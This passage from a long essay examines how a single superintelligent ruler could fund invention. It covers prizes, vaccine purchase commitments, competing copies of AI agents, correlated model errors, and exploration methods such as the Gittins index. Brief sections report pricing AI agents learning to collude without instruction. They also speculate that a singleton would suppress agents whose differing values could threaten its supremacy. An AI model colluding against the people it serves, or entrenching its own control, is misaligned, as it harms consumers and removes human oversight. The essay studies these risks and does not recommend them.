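Greater uncertainty makes more entrants worthwhile. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 5 and is otherwise worthless. The average attempt is still worth 0.5, but the sponsor now does best with 22 entrants.

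| Entrants | Best solution, values from 0 to 1 | Net value, values from 0 to 1 | Net value, long shots |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 2.76 |
| 22 | 0.96 | −0.14 | 3.41 |

Open entry may not produce the right number of entrants. A prize of 0.5 would attract ten, because each would have a one in ten chance of winning and expected winnings that just cover the cost of 0.05. In the first case, the sponsor would do better to cut the prize to 0.2, which would attract only four.

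In practice people can also choose how hard to work. Taylor found that each researcher does less as the number of rivals grows, so open entry is not the best policy. Fullerton and McAfee concluded in 1999 that the ideal number of contestants could be just two. Suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total research, as in the lobbying example, and the sponsor wants research costing 45 in all. It needs a prize of 90 with two firms but only 50 with ten. If it charges each firm its expected profit as an entry fee, which is 22.5 each with two firms, either contest costs it 45 after fees. If each firm also has to spend 2 on a laboratory, the sponsor's cost rises to 49 with two firms and 65 with ten. A single firm would have nobody to beat, so two is the cheapest number. Che and Gale also arrived at two in a 2003 paper on research contests.

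These models do not explain why real sponsors so often open their contests to everyone. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested whether uncertainty was the reason. They studied 9,661 TopCoder contests from 2001 to 2007, in which programmers in separate online rooms had 75 minutes to solve the same problems. TopCoder tried to put 20 people in each room, but some did not show up, so most rooms had between 15 and 20. This let the researchers compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem.

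Each extra competitor lowered the average score, which was 283 overall, by about 5 points. An extra competitor also lowered the best score by about 5 points on problems that drew on one field of knowledge, such as simple mathematics, but raised it by about 2 on problems that combined several fields. Of the 338 people who opened one combined problem, about the chance of scoring in a basketball game, only 47 solved it.

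The results fit the theory, but the gain on hard problems was small, and 75 minutes leaves little time for discovery. They also do not show what would happen with two entrants or two thousand. In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 755 contests and found that most people did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. A singleton that wanted one excellent answer might therefore admit more entrants, even if average performance fell.

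### Medals for farm machines

Longer contests give better evidence about invention. From 1839 to 1939, the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered prizes for new farm machinery at its annual shows. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) compiles records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards. The society usually announced its prizes a year ahead and tested the machines thoroughly. It tested reapers on working farms at harvest time, and its engineer invented an instrument to measure how hard a horse had to pull each plough.

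Between 1856 and 1872, the society rotated its prizes through three groups of machines on a fixed schedule, so any link between prizes and patents in those years is less likely to reflect a choice of fields where inventors were already busy. A gold medal was associated with about 12 to 16 per cent more patents in its category, while doubling the prize money was associated with an increase of less than 1 per cent. Brunt and colleagues found no sign that inventors had merely switched from other kinds of machinery, although some might have delayed their inventions until a prize was due.

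The evidence for medals is encouraging but thin, since the society awarded only 13 gold medals in the whole period, and the effect on patents was unclear over the full century. The medals may have worked because farmers trusted them. The cash prize covered, on average, only about a third of the price of one winning machine, so inventors must have hoped to gain mainly from later sales. A singleton could award medals very cheaply, but the medals might lose much of their value if the singleton also decided what everyone could buy.

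Some manufacturers disliked the contests. One complained in 1856 that somebody would always be looking for an improvement, with "no knowing where will be the end to it".

### Promising to buy a vaccine

A sponsor can also promise to buy a product before firms have developed it or built the factories to make it. This promise, which economists call an advance market commitment, addresses the hold-up problem. Suppose a vaccine factory costs 100 to build, and a buyer offers 150 for doses that cost another 20 to make. Once the factory exists, the buyer can lower its offer to 30, and the firm will accept because it earns 10 more than it would by leaving the factory idle. A firm that expects this will not build. The problem could be severe under a singleton, which might be the only buyer and could press for any price it liked.

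Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) found in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* that the best design depends on how close a product is to being ready. The first large test of these commitments was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. A vaccine already existed for the strains common in rich countries, and versions for poor countries were in late clinical trials, so the main need was for factories.

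Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains that firms could compete for ten-year contracts if they accepted a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. Each firm's share of the fund depended on how much it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, 15 per cent of the expected need, which entitled each to $225 million on top of the price. If the fund had simply paid a bonus per dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole fund.

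Three firms eventually developed suitable vaccines. More than 150 million children received one, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. But nobody knows how many of those children would have been vaccinated without the commitment. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had similar support but no advance commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. This is only one comparison, and Kremer, Levin and Snyder had helped to design the scheme. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of the paper, suggests further checks on its estimates.

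The price may have been higher than necessary, since both original suppliers later accepted $2.90. But a low offer could have driven the firms away, and many people would have died as a result. In one calculation, Kremer and colleagues found that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4 per cent chance that the firms would refuse the lower price.

Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, examined this scheme alongside similar commitments in Operation Warp Speed, the American covid-19 vaccine programme. They think such commitments are very promising but need other measures to support them.

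Commitments like these also attract lobbying. A firm with a nearly finished vaccine has more to gain from lobbying than one with an early idea, so sponsors may choose targets that are too easy. Politicians also have a reason to prefer easy targets, because they like to see results before they leave office. A singleton that expected to last for centuries would not share that impatience, but firms would still lobby it.

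### The longitude dispute

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s after decades of work, but had to wait until 1773 for part of the money. Khan (2015) points out in *Inventing Prizes* that even this payment came from outside the Board of Longitude, which ran the prize, and that nobody ever officially won it. Some of the people Harrison had to deal with were competing for the prize themselves. Over its lifetime, the board spent about £53,000 on awards and almost as much on salaries and other expenses.

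Even an honest judge would have found the decision difficult, because a single superb clock might give the longitude perfectly but be little use to a navy if ordinary clockmakers could not copy it. A superintelligence could reduce such disputes by writing a more precise test before the contest began. TopCoder does this with hundreds of automatic checks, although few inventions are as easy to test as a short program.

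The sponsor may also be tempted not to pay once it has seen the answer. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences offered a prize for making soda from salt. Nicolas Leblanc found a workable method but never received the prize, and the revolutionary government took his factory. Khan argues that such cases discourage later inventors. If research costs 60 and the prize is 100, an inventor who expects only an even chance of being paid will not compete. A singleton that planned to offer thousands of prizes would therefore have good reason to pay the early ones.

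A tournament that must reward the best entry prevents the sponsor from paying nobody, but it may waste money if every entry is bad. The agricultural society refused to award a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine in 1877 because none worked well enough. The American inventor Cyrus McCormick won it a year later with an improved machine. The society was probably right to refuse, but entrants could accept the decision more easily because they knew it had paid many other winners.

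### Questions the sponsor does not ask

A prize can attract thousands of solutions, but only to a problem its sponsor has thought to pose. The Royal Society of Arts in London began offering prizes in 1754, and they missed much of the Industrial Revolution. Its secretary Henry Trueman Wood later regretted that its early award records did not include James Watt, who improved the steam engine, or James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny. Wood thought only a committee of exceptional foresight could have predicted where industry was going. The society also offered a gold medal in 1777 for a way to measure sweetness, but nobody tried to win it.

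The society also refused to reward patented inventions, which explains some of its failure. *Prestige and Profit*, which matches several thousand of the society's prizes with patent records, finds that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually chose patents. But the French Society for the Encouragement of National Industry had trouble choosing questions too. By 1820 it had awarded only 42 per cent of the prize money it had offered, sometimes because others had already solved the problem or because nobody entered. Between 1802 and 1851 it gave 5.7 per cent of its awards by value to sugar and 1.2 per cent to locomotives.

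A superintelligence might well be the committee of exceptional foresight that Wood wanted. It would know which problems others had already solved, and it could probably have seen that locomotives mattered more than sugar. It would still have trouble with the smell recorder, because it could not set a prize for a device whose main uses it had not imagined.

One answer is to reward inventions that nobody asked for. The agricultural society let its judges give extra awards to unexpected machines, and it awarded 498 silver medals after announcing 205. The society also learned from an unexpected machine what to ask for next. In 1851 it gave McCormick an unplanned gold medal for a reaping machine, then offered a series of prizes for better harvesting machinery.

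These open-ended prizes are harder to run. Gallini and Scotchmer note that a sponsor has to work out the value of every invention it rewards, whereas a patent office can leave that to customers and the courts. The judges also have to recognise a good idea. Farmers could assess a reaper by watching it cut corn, but a judge shown the first smell recorder might dismiss it as an expensive novelty.

### Letting users decide

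The sponsor could avoid this judgement by paying inventors according to how many people use their inventions. Shavell and van Ypersele (2001) show in a model that letting inventors choose between a government reward and a patent can be better than offering patents alone, and the government could base such a reward on sales.

In the kettle example, the sponsor could let every manufacturer use the new method for free. The price would fall to 50, customers would buy 50 kettles, and the sponsor could pay the inventor 9 per kettle, or 450 in all. The sponsor would not have to predict how people would use the smell recorder. Its inventor would earn a little when the first plumbers bought one, and much more if recipes began to come with smells.

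Payment by use can also correct an early mistake. In 1839 the French government granted Louis Daguerre and the heir of his late partner pensions totalling 10,000 francs a year in return for Daguerre's photographic process. Two years later William Fox Talbot patented a way to print photographs from negatives, which eventually replaced Daguerre's process. A reward based on use would have moved from Daguerre to Talbot as photographers switched processes.

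The sponsor would still need to decide how much each sale was worth. If it paid 9 per sale for every invention, it would overpay for novelty pens and underpay for artificial hearts. Roin, in *Intellectual Property versus Prizes*, observes that the debate over prizes usually comes down to whether a government can set the right reward without patents to reveal what consumers value. Spulber (2014), in *Prices versus Prizes*, opposes replacing the market for inventions with government prizes because market prices help guide inventors.

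Users should also pay something themselves, because people will take almost anything that is free. Kremer and colleagues recommend this for vaccines that are still far from ready, since a vaccine could meet every technical requirement and still not be what a country needs. Inventors might buy their own products if the reward per sale were higher than the price. Sales are also a poor measure of an invention's value when it mostly benefits people who do not buy it, as a cleaner furnace does, or when it harms them, as a recorder that helps a stalker does.

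Even where sales are a good guide, the reward arrives late. The inventor has to build the first recorders before a plumber can buy one, and a promise of 9 per sale does not pay for the parts. Private lenders could advance the money if they thought the recorder would sell. But if the singleton were the only lender, the inventor would first have to persuade it that people wanted to record smells.

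## Rivalry among agents that share one designer's values

A singleton could build thousands of AI inventors, lenders and critics, give them all the values it thought best, and let them compete. It would then not have to judge every invention, such as a smell recorder, itself.

Whether rivalry among these agents would be real competition depends on what they share. Agents can share final aims, information and habits of thought, or rewards, and sharing one of these does not mean sharing the others. Two copies of a chess program have the same habits of thought but opposite rewards, because one wins only if the other loses. Two doctors may both want a patient to recover but give different advice because they trained in different hospitals. Two cafés may have different managers and regulars, while one owner collects the profits of both.

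### One aim, different information

Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, proposed studying the simplest kind of organisation first and called it a team. In Radner's (2018) definition, a team's members have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. They have no reason to deceive one another, so the theory can address what each member should know and do without addressing how to motivate them.

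In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) applied this theory to the market socialism of Lange and Lerner. In their model, one manager has an uncertain supply of a resource such as steel, and many factory managers each know only their own factory's conditions. The steel manager announces a price, and the factory managers reply with the amounts they want at that price. If the returns to steel diminish at a steady rate, this single exchange works as well as having every factory manager send the steel manager everything they know. It does slightly worse than giving every manager all the information, but the percentage loss approaches zero as the number of factories grows.

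Groves and Radner imagined the managers as computers that an engineer programs to maximise total output. This arrangement is close to a singleton with AI subordinates. Such a singleton could use prices and local knowledge without rivalry.

Team theory also helps explain when members should think alike. Suppose two engineers each have a 60 per cent chance of getting their work right. If each is designing half of a bridge, both have to be right. They succeed 60 per cent of the time if they always make the same mistakes, but only 36 per cent of the time if their mistakes are unrelated. If they are looking for a new material and one success is enough, engineers who always make the same mistakes still succeed 60 per cent of the time, but those whose mistakes are unrelated succeed 84 per cent of the time.

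Prat's *How Homogeneous Should a Team Be?* (1998) proved a much more general version of this. A team can do best with only one type of member when members' actions complement one another, as soldiers' actions do. Given some further assumptions, a team does best with at least two types when one member's action can substitute for another's, as in research. Kets and Sandroni (2015) add that homogeneous groups coordinate easily but may get stuck with an inefficient practice, whereas diverse groups often fail to coordinate but tend to reach an efficient practice when they succeed.

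None of this requires the members to want different things. A singleton could give its agents different data, tools and training while keeping their aims the same. But the manager in Prat's model hires from a labour market that already contains many types of worker, whereas a singleton would have to create the types. Team theory also assumes that the members agree on how good each outcome is, so it does not explain how they might discover something new to value.

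### Competitors with the same owners

The closest market evidence on rivals that share rewards comes from common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in competing firms. Suppose a fare cut would raise one airline's profit by 10 and lower its rival's by 14. Someone who owned only the first airline would want the cut, but an investor with equal stakes in both would lose from it.

*Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017) tested this on American air routes. It compared changes in fares with changes in common ownership on the same route, and estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. This is a large effect for an industry whose average net profit margin was 4 per cent in 2015. Passenger numbers fell where common ownership rose, so growing demand is unlikely to have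 raised the fares.

Investors might still have bought airline shares because they expected fares to rise. Azar and colleagues therefore also ran a test based on BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. Airlines were a small part of both firms' holdings, so the deal probably had little to do with air fares. The test suggested that common ownership raised fares by 10 to 12 per cent, and that the purchase alone raised them by about half a per cent.

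Azar and colleagues suggest that the owners may have let airline managers enjoy a "quiet life" by failing to press for tougher competition, without telling them to keep fares high. By contrast, some activist hedge funds with concentrated holdings have successfully pushed firms to compete harder.

Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) dispute the result in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. They find that the correlation with fares comes from the airlines' market shares, which the measure of common ownership combines with investors' stakes. Azar and colleagues replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that their test does not hold market shares fixed, because the set of airlines and routes in the data changes over time. The size of the effect therefore remains uncertain, though the incentive is easy to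 understand.

A singleton that owned every airline and wanted profit would have the strongest form of this incentive. If it instead wanted cheap, safe travel and its AI managers fully shared that aim, they would set good fares without rivals to motivate them. Rivalry would increase their effort only if the singleton rewarded each manager for its own airline's results, which is a narrower aim than good travel for everyone. The singleton would then have to guard against sabotage, as the organisers of human tournaments do.

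### What competing copies have achieved

Games provided early evidence that rivals with the same designer can improve one another. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. A program that learns to beat rock with paper may next learn to beat paper with scissors, then scissors with rock. To avoid this, DeepMind trained a league of agents in 2019 for the strategy video game StarCraft II. Some were trained to beat every opponent, while "exploiters" were rewarded for finding weaknesses in the others. The resulting program, AlphaStar, ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. One designer had created useful rivals by giving them different rewards, although much of the agents'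 variety came from the human games they had first learned to imitate.

Even extensive self-play can leave a program with a serious weakness. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a Go program that had reached superhuman strength through self-play. The opponent beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games by using an odd encircling strategy, although human amateurs could beat the opponent. KataGo had played millions of games against versions of itself without learning to defend against that strategy.

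Researchers have since used similar methods in science. In Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, agents built on one model propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament of debates. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes many versions of a program, scores them automatically and modifies the best. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 required.

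A much larger effort solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. The company encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then collected their most useful ideas and passed them on.

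OpenAI also gave its agents easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these, about the simpler Euler equations, in roughly 50 hours. The company then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 proved that the flow can break down. Putting the proof into a form a computer could check took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

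This is strong evidence that agents from one designer can make important discoveries if they have different assignments. Mathematics suits them particularly well, because one correct proof is enough and a computer can check it regardless of who wrote it. The groups do not seem to have needed a prize. They benefited from splitting up the search and sharing what they found, and OpenAI could abandon a poor line of work without a disappointed team asking to continue it.

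But OpenAI itself had rivals. It started the project after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the famous problems. It later realised that the rumours concerned the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had used several companies' AI models to solve related problems, and Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their work with its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the work helped to improve its models. Either way, the rumours made a breakthrough look possible and gave OpenAI a reason to try at once.

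Both teams also relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine, it departed radically from the computer-based methods that had come to dominate the field. The agents were very good at completing an unusual approach that others had begun, but their success does not show that they would have chosen it when most experts preferred another.

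### When every copy makes the same mistake

Adding agents does not help with a mistake that all of them make. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a problem requires an idea one model never produces. If it does not, each team of agents using that model has an independent 40 per cent chance of solving it. One team then succeeds 20 per cent of the time and ten teams succeed about 50 per cent of the time, but ten thousand teams do hardly any better than ten. If each team instead had a 20 per cent chance that was fully independent of the others, ten teams would succeed 89 per cent of the time.

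In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that algorithmic monoculture, their term for everyone using the same system, can do harm even when everyone chooses that system because it is more accurate. Suppose two firms take turns hiring one person each from three applicants, one outstanding and two ordinary. A human recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 50 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 30 per cent. A computer program ranks that applicant first 70 per cent of the time, second 5 per cent and last 25 per cent.

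If both firms use the program, one of them hires the outstanding applicant 75 per cent of the time, and they miss her only when the program ranks her last. If they use human recruiters who make unrelated mistakes, the first firm hires her half the time. When it doesn't, the second firm hires her 60 per cent of the time, so overall one of them hires her 80 per cent of the time. Yet each firm does better with the program whatever the other firm uses, so both adopt it. A singleton could avoid this outcome by requiring different methods, but it would have to accept recruiters that looked less accurate when judged individually.

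AI models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when different companies had made the models.

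Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so random guessing is a low baseline for agreement.

Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty firms, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of the same applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with fewer than 1 per cent if the firms had chosen at random. Competent recruiters would often reject the same weak applicants too, but an applicant whom the models underrated would gain little by applying elsewhere.

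Shared mistakes are especially troublesome when an AI judges a contest. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers right when they had made the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong when they had made a mistake the model had avoided. If a singleton used a judge closely related to the contestants, a contestant would be most likely to lose unfairly when it had seen something the judge had missed.

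### How alike the models' ideas are

Multiple-choice questions cannot show whether models have different ideas, so *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 100 open-ended requests, such as asking for a metaphor about time. The study collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models. Software then scored how similar the answers were. Unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones scored 1.

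A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarity scores exaggerate the problem. A metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief contain different ideas, but both are short pieces of writing about time. Pairs like this typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8, compared with about 61 per cent of all the pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported for one setting. The models therefore do seem to repeat ideas,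 but less than the original comparison suggested.

Newer models still strongly favoured one metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors from 15 recent Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, and 80.5 per cent included a river. Human writers have also liked comparing time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people do so. But Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, did include people, and found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

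A designer can reduce the sameness by changing the instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to avoid the obvious metaphor or to write as a poet known for startling images. Across twelve topics, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of the answers they could classify to about 35 per cent. But variety rose only from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas to about 4, an increase that could be due to chance. Such instructions may spread agents more evenly over ideas they already have without giving them many new ones.

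### Arguing with a copy

Another way to use copies is to make them argue. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI debaters defend different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate. AI judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. The debaters did not need different values, because each was rewarded for persuading the judge.

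The design guaranteed that one debater would defend the correct answer. A singleton could not guarantee this if none of its agents had thought of the correct answer. Without assigned sides, copies may also persuade one another of the same mistake. In 2025 Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues found that most of the benefit attributed to debate among several agents came from majority voting, which does not correct a mistake that most of the agents share.

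### Rivals that stop competing

Opposed rewards do not guarantee rivalry either. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let two simple learning programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. Each program was designed to maximise its own profit and could not send messages to the other. They still learned to charge more than the competitive price, and typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

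In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that pricing agents based on language models reached high prices without being told to collude. Their laboratory markets had few sellers, while real markets have newcomers and changing costs, so the result may not carry over. But copies of one agent may find it easier to collude than unrelated agents do, because each can predict the other's choice by considering what it would do itself.

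A singleton could compare its agents' prices with their costs and punish collusion much more easily than a competition regulator can. Collusion in research would be harder to detect, because two laboratories might both make a modest effort and nobody would know what a serious effort could have found.

### Which benefits of competition survive

Agents with one designer don't need rivalry to make them work hard if they fully share the singleton's aims. If they don't, separate rewards can motivate them, as long as the singleton prevents collusion and sabotage. Failures can also be easy to remove, because an overseer can stop a poor program and give its computers to a better one without putting anybody out of work. The overseer may still be tempted, though, to finish a project that should never have started.

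Agents that share one designer's values can do only part of the work of discovery, which is to search a huge number of possibilities. The Navier–Stokes result suggests that this search may be very valuable when a reliable test exists. The agents are less useful when they and the judge overlook the same thing, or when nobody yet knows what a good result would look like. Thousands of copies may also lack an advantage of independent funders, whose mistakes are at least independent of one another.

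When agents share one designer's values, people have only a weak form of exit, the ability to leave one provider for another. A patient could leave one AI doctor for another with a better manner or more experience of back pain. But if the designer had given every doctor the wrong view of when to prolong life, changing doctors would not help.

The singleton could try to solve these problems by building agents with different values. In its early work on AlphaStar, DeepMind gave some agents an extra incentive to build a particular kind of unit, which led them to explore strategies they might otherwise have dropped. A singleton could similarly create some investors that cared unusually strongly about silence and others that cared about craftsmanship. They would back different inventions, and some might notice benefits the singleton had underrated.

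This would make the agents varied but only partly independent. If one adviser writes different plans for ten teams, the teams will try different things, but none will have a plan the adviser could not imagine. The agents would be more independent if their values came from elsewhere, such as from training by different communities or from their own experience. They would also need to keep those values after the singleton came to dislike them. But an agent that wanted something very different might eventually threaten the singleton's supremacy, so the singleton would have a reason to allow only differences it considered harmless.

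It may be easier to let people supply the differences in values. A thousand copies of one assistant could all aim to help whoever employs them and still pursue different projects if their employers wanted different things. The inventor of the smell recorder could use one copy to design it while her neighbour used another to breed quieter geese. Even then, the copies might give both of them much the same advice about which ideas were worth pursuing.

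## Whether one decision-maker can sincerely fund what it judges inferior

The inventor could ignore her assistant's advice if she had money of her own. If she needs a grant from the singleton, she is asking it to pay for an idea it considers worse than the alternatives. A sensible funder sometimes does this, for several reasons. Some of these reasons no longer apply once the funder is sure the idea is bad, which is when the inventor most needs the money.

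### Paying to find out

Suppose doctors have a treatment that cures 60 per cent of patients and a new one that nobody has tried. The new treatment's success rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, with every rate equally likely, so it has a 50 per cent chance of curing the first patient. If the doctors have only one patient to treat, they should use the old treatment.

If more patients are coming, they could try the new treatment once. They would keep using it after a success, which would raise its estimated cure rate to two-thirds, and return to the old treatment after a failure, which would lower the estimate to a third. This plan gives each later patient about a 63 per cent chance of a cure. Over two patients it produces 1.13 cures on average, fewer than the 1.2 from the old treatment alone. Both plans produce 2.4 cures over four patients, and over ten the trial produces more, 6.2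 compared with 6.0.

Economists call choices like this bandit problems, after the "one-armed bandits" in casinos. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that the best policy for many of them is to give each option a score, now called the Gittins index, and always choose the option with the highest score. According to *Gittins Allocation Indices*, the index combines an option's expected payoff with the value of the information that choosing it would bring. If each patient counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, the untried treatment scores about 0.70, so it is worth trying in place of any treatment that works less than 70 per cent of the time. If it had already cured 500 of 1,000 patients, it would score barely above 0.50, because little would be left to learn.

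The index is exactly optimal only for a limited range of problems, as Scully and Terenin (2025) acknowledge in *The Gittins Index*. In a bandit problem, for instance, it is optimal only if trying one option reveals nothing about the others, which is rarely true of research projects. Thompson sampling is more flexible, and *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) says it is widely used because it needs little computing. The method picks each option with the probability that it is best, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. At first there is a 40 per cent chance that the new treatment beats the old one, so the doctors use it 40 per cent of the time. That share falls to about 17 per cent if the treatment cures 10 of its first 20 patients, and to about 0.2 per cent if it cures 100 of its first 200.

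A funder that follows either method is sincere, because it would be glad to find that the new option was better. But it funds the option to get information, so its support falls as it becomes more certain. It may also give up too early. With the Gittins index, a single failure lowers the new treatment's score to about 0.50, and the doctors never use it again. If the treatment's true success rate is 80 per cent, they lose a better treatment this way at least a fifth of the time. Giving more weight to later patients reduces this risk. If each patient counted for only 1 per cent less than the one before, the untried treatment would score about 0.87, and the doctors would still use it after a first failure.

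These methods account only for ignorance the funder knows it has. The singleton in the earlier example expected 2 per cent of households to keep a smell recorder. If it was also nearly certain that the figure was below 3 per cent, it would see almost no value in a trial, however patient it was.

### Letting either evaluator say yes

A singleton could guard against mistakes it doesn't know about by letting others approve projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways to organize approval. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, a project that one evaluator rejects can still go to another.

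Suppose each evaluator accepts 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If two evaluators must both approve a project, they accept 64 per cent of the good projects and 9 per cent of the bad. If either can approve it, they accept 96 per cent of the good and 51 per cent of the bad. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares these two rules with committees, such as three evaluators who decide by majority.

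The best rule depends on how much a good project is worth. The table assumes that 10 of 100 projects are good and that each bad project accepted loses 1.

| Approval needed from | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Net gain if a good project gains 5 | Net gain if a good project gains 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A single evaluator | 80% | 30% | 13 | 373 |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% | 24 | 312 |
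| Either of two | 96% | 51% | 2 | 434 |
| Two of three | 90% | 22% | 25 | 429 |

Being strict works better when successes are modest, but very large successes justify letting one enthusiast go ahead, even though about half of the bad projects then get through too.

If the evaluators are copies that always agree, every rule accepts 80 per cent of the good projects and 30 per cent of the bad, so adding evaluators doesn't help. AI models often make the same mistakes, so a singleton that used them as evaluators would get less benefit than the table shows.

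No evaluator in a polyarchy has to fund a project it thinks is bad. Even if the singleton dislikes a project, an evaluator that sincerely likes it can approve it. This works only if the singleton lets the approval stand. If the singleton reviews every project that either evaluator has accepted, and is as accurate as they are, the combined system accepts 77 per cent of the good projects and 15 per cent of the bad. With good projects worth 50, the net gain falls from 434 to 370, slightly less than a single evaluator would achieve alone. A superintelligence would probably be a much better judge than this, but its veto would still block the very projects that other evaluators had understood and it had not.

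### A monarch with perfect judgement

Even a ruler who never misjudged the evidence would have a reason to back weaker ideas. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who controls all scientists and has "an unerring eye" for the merits of their theories. In his example, chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule can use X-ray pictures or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method is more promising, so they all use it and never find the answer, because only guesswork would have worked.

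Suppose there are 100 chemists. With unlimited effort, the X-ray method would have a 60 per cent chance of success and guesswork a 30 per cent chance, and at most one method can work. Each extra chemist on a method adds less than the one before. In one of Kitcher's formulas, n chemists have a chance of p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance with unlimited effort and k determines how quickly the chance approaches p as chemists are added. If k is 0.05, the monarch should assign 57 chemists to X-rays and 43 to guesswork, which gives an 83 per cent chance of success, compared with 60 per cent if all 100 work on X-rays.

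The monarch has no doubt about which method is better, so this support lasts longer than the doctors' support for their new treatment. If guesswork had only a 1 per cent chance, the monarch would still assign 9 chemists to it, and would assign none only if its chance fell below about 0.4 per cent. But the monarch still estimates the chances, and a singleton that wrongly put guesswork at 0.1 per cent would close it down.

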